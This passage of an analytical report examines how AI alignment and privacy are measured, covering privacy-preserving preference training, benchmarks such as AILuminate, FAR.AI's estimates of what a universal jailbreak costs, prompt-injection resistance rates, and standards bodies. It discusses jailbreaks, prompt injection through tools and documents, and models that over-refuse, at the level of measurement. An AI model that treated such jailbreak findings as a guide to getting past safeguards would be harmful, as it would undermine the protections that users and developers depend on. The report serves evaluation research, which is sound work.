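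One privacy measure was the probability the model gave to the hidden part of an identifier after seeing the visible part. On the larger model, the average logarithm of this probability fell from −7.3 with no privacy pairs to −31.9 with the most. The drop shows that the training taught the model to avoid those strings. It does not show that the model memorised less, because the model trained without privacy pairs had never seen the identifiers and so had nothing to leak.

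The other measure was membership inference on the training pairs. On the larger model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.80 without privacy pairs to 0.60 with the most. Yang and colleagues then split the result by type of pair. With the most privacy pairs, the AUC was 0.81 for both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, about the same as without privacy pairs, and 0.49 for the privacy pairs. So the overall figure fell largely because the test now included pairs on which the attack did no better than chance. With 269 privacy pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were harder to detect, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, but these subsets are small and come from only three training runs.

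*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects only a person's choice between two answers. A choice between two answers about abortion, for example, could reveal someone's political views. The guarantee assumes the attacker already knows the prompt and both answers, so it would not protect a patient's name in a prompt.

The simplest way to hide a preference is to swap the preferred and rejected answers at random. An epsilon of 1 requires swapping about 27 per cent of the pairs, which teaches the model many wrong preferences. The new method, PrivDPO, instead randomly rescales each pair's effect on the model while keeping the average effect correct. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PrivDPO at an epsilon of 1 ranked 63.6 per cent of unseen pairs as people had, compared with 60.3 per cent for random swapping and 64.8 per cent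 for ordinary DPO.

To measure leakage, Jiang and colleagues had an attacker guess people's preferences from the model. They calculated how much the alignment training improved the guesses on training pairs and subtracted the improvement on unseen pairs. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the difference was 9.8 percentage points for ordinary DPO and almost zero for PrivDPO at an epsilon of 0.5.

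The PrivDPO study did not test safety separately. GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it could have chosen an answer that was more helpful but less safe. It chose PrivDPO's answers over ordinary DPO's in 40 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A hospital could not use these results to choose between adding privacy pairs and using PrivDPO, because the two studies have no privacy or safety measure in common.

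### What a reward score leaves out

In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) protected the whole training example, both the text and the preference. They measured alignment with a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like an answer. The table shows the average reward score over 300 prompts for two models trained with DPO and the researchers' preferred training algorithm.

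| Epsilon | Llama-8B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.598 | 1.153 |
| 1 | 1.493 | 1.097 |
| 2 | 1.702 | 1.284 |
| 3 | 1.881 | 1.424 |
| 10 | 1.874 | 1.436 |
| No privacy | 1.873 | 1.451 |

Llama scored slightly higher with an epsilon of 3 than with no privacy protection. But the prompts covered factual knowledge, reasoning, summarising and creative writing, so the scores do not measure how often the model refuses harmful requests or how well it resists jailbreaks. The results do not measure what it leaks either, because epsilon is a calculated limit on leakage and the researchers did not attack the models. A fluent answer that included a patient's home address could still earn a high reward.

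The gap between 1.881 and 1.873 is also too small to interpret without error bars. If both models answered the same 300 prompts, the gap would be convincing only if the per-prompt differences in score had a standard deviation below about 0.08. For two separately trained models, those differences almost certainly vary more than that. A similar result appears as 1.861 in the paper's text but 1.853 in its table, a discrepancy about as large as the gap. On GPT-2, the scores are in the expected order, with the non-private model scoring best.

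By the same calculation, the gap of 0.39 between epsilons of 1 and 3 on Llama would still be detectable with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. Error bars should also cover repeated training runs, because each run adds different random noise.

Both models scored higher at an epsilon of zero, where they could learn practically nothing from the preference data, than at an epsilon of 1. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score at 1 to overwhelming noise. If they are right, a developer who insisted on an epsilon of 1 would have done better to skip the preference training.

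The researchers repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and found similar trends, but those scores are hard to accept as independent confirmation. They compared DPO with another form of preference training, PPO, at eight privacy levels. With two of the three training algorithms, the PPO score is exactly 0.0250 below the DPO score at every level. Models trained separately with random noise would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount, to four decimal places, in all 16 comparisons.

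### Refusing to answer and having nothing to leak

Broad benchmarks of trustworthiness test alignment and privacy side by side, but a privacy score in one of them may be partly a refusal score. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the tests into nine areas. The privacy area has four:

- prompts that try to make the model reproduce Enron email addresses
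- passages from European human rights cases, to see whether the model continues them with the real names, dates and places
- requests for items such as someone's bank details, which the model should refuse
- scenarios in which the model's judgements about privacy should match people's

Only the email and court tests check for leaks. A model that has memorised nothing might answer a request for a home address by making one up, and so fail the refusal test without leaking anything. Another model might refuse every direct request but still complete a court document with the real names.

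The privacy score is the average of the four tests, so it can hide this difference. Suppose one model scores 0.6 and 0.7 on the leak tests, 1.0 on refusals and 0.9 on judgement, while another scores 0.9 and 0.9 on leaks, 0.6 on refusals and 0.8 on judgement. Both average 0.80, but the second leaks much less.

The scale also distorts the privacy score. For the judgement test, Deniz and colleagues convert a correlation between −1 and 1 into a score between 0 and 1. If a model's judgements have no relation to people's, its correlation of zero becomes 0.5, which adds 12.5 points out of 100 to its privacy score.

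Combining refusals and leaks in one privacy score matters for their conclusion that privacy is almost independent of other qualities and that standard alignment does not address it. Across models, privacy had an average absolute correlation of only 0.13 with the other eight areas. But its correlation with safety alignment, the area most relevant to that conclusion, was 0.38. That is about as strong as the −0.39 correlation between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, which they treat as evidence of a real trade-off. Safety training might raise the privacy score by teaching models to refuse, and the combined score cannot show whether it also reduces leaks.

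Some models do well on alignment and badly on privacy, or the reverse. Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 for resisting jailbreaks and 48.4 for privacy, while GPT-4o, an older model, scored 51.4 and 91.1. The study also reports that privacy fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the model it labels "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini. The fall may be due as much to the switch from a full-sized model to a small one as to the change of generation.

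### Adding the scores together

Even if both scores measured exactly what a buyer wanted, combining them would require a decision about how much each one counts. Suppose system A scores 0.90 on safety and 0.60 on privacy, and system B scores 0.75 and 0.80. Let w be the weight on safety, so that privacy has the remaining 1 − w. The combined scores are

A: 0.90w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.30w

B: 0.75w + 0.80(1 − w) = 0.80 − 0.05w.

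Systems A and B score equally when 0.35w = 0.20, or w ≈ 0.57, where w is the weight given to safety. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 0.775 to 0.750. If safety counts for 70 per cent, A scores higher, by 0.810 to 0.765. The ranking changes only because the weight does, and further testing would not show which weight is right.

An average also lets a good score make up for a bad one. If a hospital requires at least 0.70 on privacy, it would reject system A whatever the weights. Huang and colleagues, whose TrustGen benchmark gives each model an overall score out of 100, warn that a high score does not mean a model is trustworthy in every context.

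Deniz and colleagues examined how much their overall score depends on the weights given to its nine areas. The score weights the areas equally, so they recalculated it for the 15 best models with weights meant for particular uses. The healthcare weights, for instance, emphasise privacy, safety and avoiding false statements. The table gives the resulting ranks of four models.

| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Research |
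|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these gaps are tiny. Claude Haiku 4.5 leads GPT-5 mini by 81.6 to 81.2 in the healthcare ranking, and each model answered most prompts only once.

The scores also depend on the judges. The study divides the tests among a panel of judges instead of having them all vote on each answer. Some tests have their own specialised judge, and the rest are scored by GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that is also sixth in the ranking. When the researchers had a second model, Gemma3-27B, rescore the tests, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. This is good evidence that choosing between these two judges makes little difference to the broad pattern, though small errors could still change the order of models less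 than a point apart.

To see whether the results depended on their chosen weights, Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. The broad tiers held. On average, about 89 per cent of pairs of models kept the same order as under equal weights, and one of the top four models came first in 82 per cent of the draws. The order within the top tier changed more, as eight different models came first at least once and, on average, only two thirds of the original top five stayed in the top five.

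The stability of the tiers helps rule out weak models, but it is less reassuring for a buyer with strong priorities, because random weights rarely favour one area heavily. With nine areas, privacy gets more than 30 per cent of the total weight in only about 6 per cent of draws. If a hospital gave privacy 30 per cent and divided the rest equally, GPT-4o would move from seventh place to first, despite scoring 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks, compared with 90.2 for GPT-5 mini.

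## Shared tests and standards, and why none is used by all

A hospital can decide how much weight to give safety and privacy, but it needs scores it can compare across systems. Several organisations are trying to provide them. The most fully specified tests cover only part of what a hospital needs to know, and the broader guidance leaves most choices to whoever runs the test.

### AILuminate's grades

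AILuminate is probably the most complete shared test of alignment. Its publisher, the non-profit association MLCommons, has tested 109 models so far. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have contributed to its work on AI risk.

For each language, the official safety test has 12,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons keeps these private and makes another 12,000 public for practice. A panel of judge models decides whether each answer violates a written standard. According to *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the prompts imitate two kinds of user, one unsophisticated and one with technical knowledge. The score depends on the model's answer, whatever the user intended.

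One category covers privacy harms, but the test evaluates only the content of single answers. A good score would therefore not show that the model's training data is safe from extraction or membership inference.

Most of the grades compare a system's share of violating answers with that of a reference system. The table shows the cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Compared with the reference system | Share of answers that violate the standard |
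|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many violations | Over 46.3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Excellent | Fixed goal, not relative | Under 0.1% |

The reference system's share of violations must therefore be about 15.4 per cent. The grades are coarse, since a system could rise from 8 to 23 per cent violations and still be graded Good.

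Chance affects these results much less than those of most published tests. With 12,000 prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error around 15.4 per cent is about 0.6 points, and for a single category of 1,000 prompts it is about 2.2 points. The judges' mistakes matter more. Even a perfectly safe system could earn Excellent only if the judges wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of its answers. No system has earned that grade for safety in either version 1.0 of the safety test or the draft jailbreak test.

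### The same systems under attack

The draft jailbreak test, version 0.5, came out in October 2025. MLCommons tested 39 systems with ordinary harmful prompts, then repeated the test with widely known jailbreaks added. It used the same judges and grades both times, which removes one of the most common reasons two success rates can't be compared.

MLCommons reports that all 39 systems scored worse under attack than without it. Four still kept their grade, which is possible because each grade covers a range of scores. Of the other 35, 29 fell by one grade and six fell by two, five of them from Good to Poor.

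The main measure is the Resilience Gap, which is the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack. It is useful to a developer improving one system, but it can mislead a buyer comparing two. Suppose system A gives safe answers 95 per cent of the time without an attack and 80 per cent under attack, while the figures for system B are 60 and 55 per cent. B has the smaller gap, 5 points against 15, but is much less safe in both conditions.

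Judges' errors also shrink the gap. By the formula for a judge's expected rate, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's true and false positive rates. MLCommons has since released version 1.0 of the jailbreak test. If its judges' error rates were the same with and without an attack, a true gap of 20 points would appear as

(0.836 − 0.379) × 20, or about 9 points.

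A hospital could not have used the draft results to choose a supplier. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable parameters, did not name them, and took the prompts from the public practice set. It also warned that the judges' error rates were "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm among others, to turn benchmark results into a risk label for non-specialist buyers. MLCommons also plans versions for particular regions and industries. A hospital could use a label more easily than a table of violation rates, but the judges' errors would still affect the label and would be harder to see.

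### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, measures how much an attack costs. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, using a toolkit that automatically combines known types of jailbreak. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It then estimated what an attacker using the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

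| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every field tested, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, so probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so probably over $14,000 |

Beyer and colleagues found that both the effort and the success rate usually vary in comparisons of attacks. FAR.AI solves this problem by fixing the required success rate and measuring the effort. The difference between $58 and $14,000 is also far too large to come from the small technical choices that shift an ordinary success rate by ten or twenty points.

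The $14,000 figure is a lower bound for this toolkit, like the bound one can calculate when an attack never succeeds. A better toolkit might find a jailbreak for less. FAR.AI says its headline costs assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Its judges also missed almost a quarter of the jailbreaks that human labellers marked as successful. FAR.AI may therefore have rejected some attacks that did work on three quarters of the requests, and the true costs may be lower.

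The leaderboard's score does not count over-refusal, so a model that refused every request would rank first. A hospital would learn more from the leaderboard about the risk of a model giving bomb-making instructions than about the risks of its advice on medication.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks for which another developer already has a working defence, so no developer can object that it is impossible to meet. Failing it is strong evidence of weak protection, but passing it is much weaker evidence of good protection because FAR.AI did not try every attack. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, which seems a sensible use for a minimum standard.

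### Official guidance

NIST has published several documents on evaluating AI, but none of them names a test of alignment or privacy that everyone should run.

NIST's AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, is the closest thing to a general method. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 still links to that draft, so a final version had probably not appeared by then.

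AI 800-3 covers uncertainty, the last of the six elements. NIST shows that margins of error are wider for performance on all similar questions than for performance on the benchmark's own questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ in general.

NIST's statisticians also modelled the results of 22 models on three common benchmarks to find the sources of variation. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on both a set of simple table problems and a set of logical fallacy problems, but results varied more between questions on the tables, while repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacies. The same analysis would help in testing for jailbreaks, because repeated attempts are most useful to an attacker when the model's answers to one request vary. But the three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning,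 not refusals or leaks.

NIST published two further documents for systems in use. In AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe methods and common terms for monitoring AI after deployment as "nascent". AI 200-2, the draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026, describes four stages by which an organisation designs an assessment around its own objectives. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework lets organisations build evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". Two hospitals could therefore follow all four stages and produce results that cannot be compared.

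NIST's other recent programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), announced in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. Developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data, and NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring. The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). The same design could work for refusals, but the programme does not yet test them.

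The International Network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes red-team testing (deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards), agents that use tools over many steps, and the interpretation of results. A hospital whose evaluator followed the guidance would still have to decide for itself whether the score was good enough.

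Some of the advice would nevertheless improve tests of alignment. The International Network tells evaluators not to tune their prompts on the items used for the final score, and suggests setting aside 20 to 30 per cent of the items for that score. This prevents a common mistake but makes small tests less precise. Of the 313 forbidden requests in IBM's test, only 63 to 94 would count towards the final score. The margin of error for a rate of 50 per cent would then be 10 to 12 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the full set. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and for a set this small, writing more requests would make sense.

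### Formal standards

Formal standards currently give more guidance on how a company should manage AI than on how to measure it. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a systematic process for managing AI systems, but MLCommons notes that it does not specify the metrics needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable.

Goel and colleagues suggest how a benchmark could fill this gap. A company could set a maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard before release and repeat the test whenever the model changes. An auditor could then check the records. But each company would choose its own maximum, so two companies with the same certificate could accept very different risks.

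Terminology is further along. According to Goel and colleagues, a coming update to another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, describes jailbreaking and states that nobody can prevent it entirely. NIST is also preparing a "zero draft" on testing, which standards bodies can use as a starting point, and published an outline in 2025. It intends the draft to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. The draft would help people design a suitable approach for each system, so it too would leave them to choose the data and the scoring rule.

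The European Union has asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. The first deadline, in 2025, passed before the standards were ready. General-purpose models also have a code of practice, which, according to the International Network, requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is not caused by a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Two tests could meet all three requirements and still measure different things.

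The table shows what each effort settles. NIST's guide to differential privacy claims, SP 800-226, is the nearest equivalent for privacy.

| Effort | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate safety test | Target quantity, data, a simple threat model, procedure, scoring rule | Longer conversations, local rules, leaks of training data |
| AILuminate jailbreak test | The same, with known attacks | Longer conversations, attacks adapted to one system |
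| AI Security Leaderboard | Target quantity, threat model, procedure, scoring rule | Ordinary use, over-refusal, leaks |
| AITE | Data, procedure and scoring rule for its own tasks | Alignment and privacy, so far |
| AI 800-3 | Methods for estimating uncertainty | The other five elements |
| AI 800-2 and the International Network's guidance | Good practice for planning, running and recording a test | Which quantity, data and threat model to use |
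| AI 200-2 | Stages for designing an assessment | The content of all six elements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management process | The content of all six elements |

### Why developers and researchers do not converge

Nobody has to use any of these tests. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed that tests of ability were fairly standardised, but that no mechanism ensured developers ran the same safety tests. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and researchers had used only 12 of these to evaluate leading models by March 2024. So they ran five benchmarks on 24 models themselves. Outsiders can do this without a developer's cooperation if the model is available to the public, but they can't make the developer report the results.

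A voluntary test also lets developers publish only the results that make them look good. A company that expects a Poor grade can report its own benchmark instead, and buyers cannot tell whether it had a good reason to avoid the common test. Developers' involvement in MLCommons helps make its test practical but gives companies a say in how others will judge them.

Researchers may have little incentive to use or maintain shared software. Toolkits such as Inspect and Moonshot query models and record results, and the International Network recommends using them. They would remove some of the small differences in code that changed the success rate of the GCG attack. But a toolkit supports the methods its programmers planned for, so researchers with a new kind of attack may find it quicker to write their own code. Maintaining a toolkit for years also leads to fewer publications than inventing a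 benchmark. These incentives probably help explain why 137 of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue have stale code.

Secrecy is harder to avoid because developers may train on test questions that are public, either deliberately or by collecting them from the internet with other data. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI built it with NIST's AI centre and kept the data private because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill.

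But hidden questions are difficult for outsiders to check. Chouldechova and colleagues read all ten "forbidden" political requests and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. If the requests had been private, they could not have done this, and readers would have had to trust the published success rate. A reasonable compromise is to let independent reviewers read a hidden test under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many items they found faulty.

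Hiding questions from a developer is also difficult when the developer runs the model, because testing a closed chatbot normally requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but a sequestered testbed such as AITE's offers stronger protection if the model runs inside it. In tests of membership inference, by contrast, the tester needs data that the developer has.

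Even a test that everyone adopted would need continual updating. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that evaluations "are being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure". A test that every model passes cannot separate good models from very good ones, and old attacks become poor evidence once developers have trained models to resist them. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, found in its own evaluation that a company may withdraw the model that judges the answers, which breaks the test. Replacing the judge would make later scores hard to compare with earlier ones unless the tester had both judges score the same answers.

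The official bodies have not been very stable either. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has recently been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its consortium with industry grew to about 280 members, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has shared no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the consortium's 2026 reorganisation added one group to write draft testing standards and another to design templates for documenting tests. The templates may prove more useful than the draft standards, because developers could adopt them without first agreeing on a test.

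### The case for one common test

The case for a single test rests on five premises:

1. Buyers and regulators need to compare systems from different developers.
2. Two results are comparable only if they measure the same thing accurately.
3. People who design their own tests will usually measure different things.
4. One test can measure what most buyers need to know.
5. Its scores will keep their meaning after developers learn what is in it.

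If all five are true, there is a strong case for everyone adopting the same test.

A hospital choosing between two suppliers clearly needs to compare their systems. Comparison is less clearly needed when the hospital has one system and wants to know whether it is safe enough. Knowing that the system is better than a reference system doesn't help much with that decision if the reference gives harmful answers to 15 per cent of prompts.

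Results must measure the same thing to be comparable, which is close to true by definition. But tests can measure the same property with different material, as Chouldechova and colleagues show with their example of toxic speech in English and French. The need for comparability therefore supports a common definition more directly than a common dataset.

Much evidence shows that people who design their own tests measure different things. Huang and colleagues compared the best of 392 answers with a single answer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported prompt injection in three different ways. Their figures are not comparable, even if none of them meant to deceive.

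The claim that one test could serve most buyers is much weaker. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, describes an evaluation of language models that recommend houses. The concern was racial steering, which means recommending different neighbourhoods to people of different races. Each recommendation might look harmless by itself, so a judge checking single answers for violent or hateful content would find nothing wrong. NFHA argues that existing benchmarks were not designed to find this kind of discrimination, and that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if its designers test for the wrong thing.

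A single test is possible if it covers only harms that concern nearly everyone, such as help with building weapons, as AILuminate and FAR.AI's leaderboard show. The hospital would still need its own test for medical advice, and the bank would need one for financial advice. On financial advice, six judge models agreed no better than chance about which answers were safe.

One objection to the remaining premise, that scores keep their meaning, is that a common test encourages developers to train their models for it. NFHA warns that evaluation frameworks often become targets for developers to optimise. This is not always bad, since a model trained to handle thousands of varied harmful requests is probably safer. It is a problem when the model learns something specific to the test, as when ECO's unlearning classifier recognised a word that the testing software had added to the questions.

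Hidden prompts only partly protect against developers training their models to pass the test. Suppose a system gives violating answers to 2 per cent of AILuminate's practice prompts and 9 per cent of the hidden ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, that gap would be too large to be chance, and would suggest that the developer had trained on the practice set. But if both rates were 2 per cent, the model might still have learned to recognise the style that the two sets share. New prompts by different writers would be a better check. MLCommons will need that check more than most test providers, because it plans to offer developers practice tests for tuning their models as well as official tests.

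The objection also applies to some extent to every known test, including a developer's own. A single shared test makes the problem worse because every developer has the same target, and any flaw the test fails to detect can go unnoticed across the industry. Several tests written by different people would be less vulnerable to this, provided it was clear what each one measured.

The argument supports common definitions, a shared minimum test and common reporting rules, but not a single test that replaces all others.

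### Common procedures with local content

A middle position is to standardise the test method but let testers choose the requests. Everyone would define success in the same form, allow the same numbers of attempts, check the judge against human labels and report margins of error. A hospital would write medical requests, a bank would write financial ones, and each would set its own limit on acceptable risk.

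Tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a recent benchmark that 307 contributors wrote in African languages including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. They submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave, and the organisers kept 4,216 after checking them. A translated English test would probably miss many of the local references and ways of asking.

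It also shows the limits of comparing local results. Swahili has a third of the tests, about 1,400, while Akan has about 135. At a failure rate of around 50 per cent, the margin of error would be about 3 points for Swahili and 8 for Akan. The requests in one language may also be harder than those in another, which more data would not fix. If a model failed 20 per cent of the Swahili tests and 30 per cent of the Akan ones, that would not show it was less safe in Akan. Results for two models would be comparable if both were given the same Akan tests under the same procedure.

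The same limit applies to hospitals and banks. Common procedures would let a hospital compare two suppliers on its own requests, but not compare its result with a bank's. That is a small loss, because the hospital only needs to choose a supplier for its own use. The greater danger is that suppliers would write the "local" requests themselves and choose easy ones, which would bring back the original problem while making the results look more official. The buyer or an independent body should therefore write the requests.

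A stronger objection is that a small hospital cannot write hundreds of good requests, label answers by hand and repeat the work whenever a supplier changes its model. Hospitals with similar needs could share the work. If ten of them wrote 80 requests each, the combined 800 would be roughly enough to detect a five-point difference between two systems. They could keep the requests private and replace some of them every year. AITE already lets organisations submit their own data and assesses leading models on it. A similar service for refusals and leaks would spare each hospital from building its own testbed.

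Common procedures are almost the only way to standardise tests for leaks of training data, because no outside organisation can write a dataset that tests whether a model leaks a particular hospital's records. A standard could require developers to set aside a random sample before training, plant invented records among the real ones, and let an independent tester measure how many an attacker can detect. Developers could all use the same definition of a leak, the same attacks and the same false positive rate, even though their records would differ. They would have to agree to this before training the model.

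## Whether a test result holds in the deployed system

If every developer ran the same test in the same way, with an accurate judge and thousands of requests, their scores would be comparable but could still be a poor guide to how the systems perform in a hospital. A hospital choosing between two suppliers needs the system that does better in the test to do better in service too. Deciding whether one system is safe enough is more demanding, because the failure rate measured in the test must also hold in service.

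### The model and the product

Developers often test a model alone, but customers use a product that adds hidden instructions, filters, documents and tools. OpenAI ran the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the product's other safeguards switched off. The jailbreak results therefore measure one of several layers of protection, and attacks should succeed less often against the finished product. But the results for users under 18 include those safeguards, so a reader has to check whether each table describes a model or a product.

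Separate tests of a model and a filter are not enough to calculate the deployed system's failure rate. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of harmful requests, and the filter catches 80 per cent of harmful answers in its own test. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, 1 per cent of harmful requests would produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. But a disguised request that gets past the model may also produce an answer that the filter misses. If the filter caught only half of the model's harmful answers, the figure would be 2.5 per cent.

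Some additions make a product less safe. Tools and documents expose it to prompt injection. Opus 4.6, for example, was much easier to attack through a graphical interface than in a restricted coding environment. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of hidden instructions in the company's own test, up from 96.23 per cent. If that rate applied to every attack independently, an assistant that met 100 of them would have about a 19 per cent chance of following at least one. The risk in deployment therefore depends on how many hostile files and web pages the assistant reads, which no test of the model can measure.

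Testing the whole service is better, but it helps to change one thing at a time. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested an open model in two configurations. In one, the developer hosted the model, with step-by-step reasoning on and a filter active. In the other, an outside company hosted it, with reasoning off and no filter. Comparing the two can show that the configuration matters, but a buyer could not tell from the comparison how much protection the filter provided.

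### Test requests and real requests

OpenAI built its main safety test from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The company warns that the test's error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, where failures should be rarer.

Choosing requests this way also favours new models over old ones. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on its own random 5 per cent of requests. If a tester keeps only the requests on which the older model failed, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on about 5 per cent. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, but it says it expects its older models to score lower on one jailbreak test because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. For half of those prompts, OpenAI used an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training. That is a good check on whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks,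 but it does not remove the older models' disadvantage.

Language is a simpler mismatch, since most safety benchmarks are in English only. Suppose a hospital's chatbot fails on 1 per cent of English requests and 10 per cent of requests in other languages, and 30 per cent of its patients write in other languages. Its overall failure rate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%,

but an English test would report 1 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) The same calculation works for any difference between the test requests and the real ones, provided the tester knows the failure rate for each type of request and how common each type is. A hospital can count its own requests by language, but it can't look up a failure rate that nobody has measured.

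Most test prompts are also short and get a single answer. A patient may talk to a chatbot for an hour, or paste in several pages of notes. OpenAI now tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. A model could refuse every openly dangerous request in a single-answer test and still miss the danger in such a conversation. OpenAI also uses automated attackers that adjust each message to the model's previous answer, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do.

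### Doing the same task twice

An agent that uses tools over many steps can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent, built on the now old GPT-5, that attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78 per cent of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 per cent. On about 42 per cent of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so the result of a single run depended partly on luck.

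An average success rate hides this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure consistency separately. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall consistency is the average over all tasks.

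Suppose two agents both succeed in 60 per cent of their runs. Agent A always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so its consistency is 1. Agent B completes every task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. A hospital could give its staff the 40 tasks that A fails, but it couldn't divide the work this way with B, which might fail any task on any run.

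Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistance, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice wherever the provider allowed it. With only five runs, the measure overstates the consistency of unstable agents. An agent whose results were coin flips would score 0.2 on average, not 0. Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on general assistance, while accuracy rose much more.

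The agents generally handled simulated technical faults well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which would matter more to a bank than most harms in a safety benchmark.

The study covers only two benchmarks, runs agents in only one way on each, and includes just 26 customer-service tasks after excluding 24 with errors. It also leaves out deliberate attacks and alignment with human values. Its results therefore measure how reliably agents do legitimate work, not how often they refuse requests. *The Instability of Safety* found that refusals also vary between runs.

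In March 2026, the same Princeton team asked NIST to change its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and that evaluators should publish how much results vary between runs of the same task. It adds that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone. For example, a nurse can correct a badly drafted letter before posting it, but an agent acting alone could cancel the wrong appointment before anyone notices the mistake.

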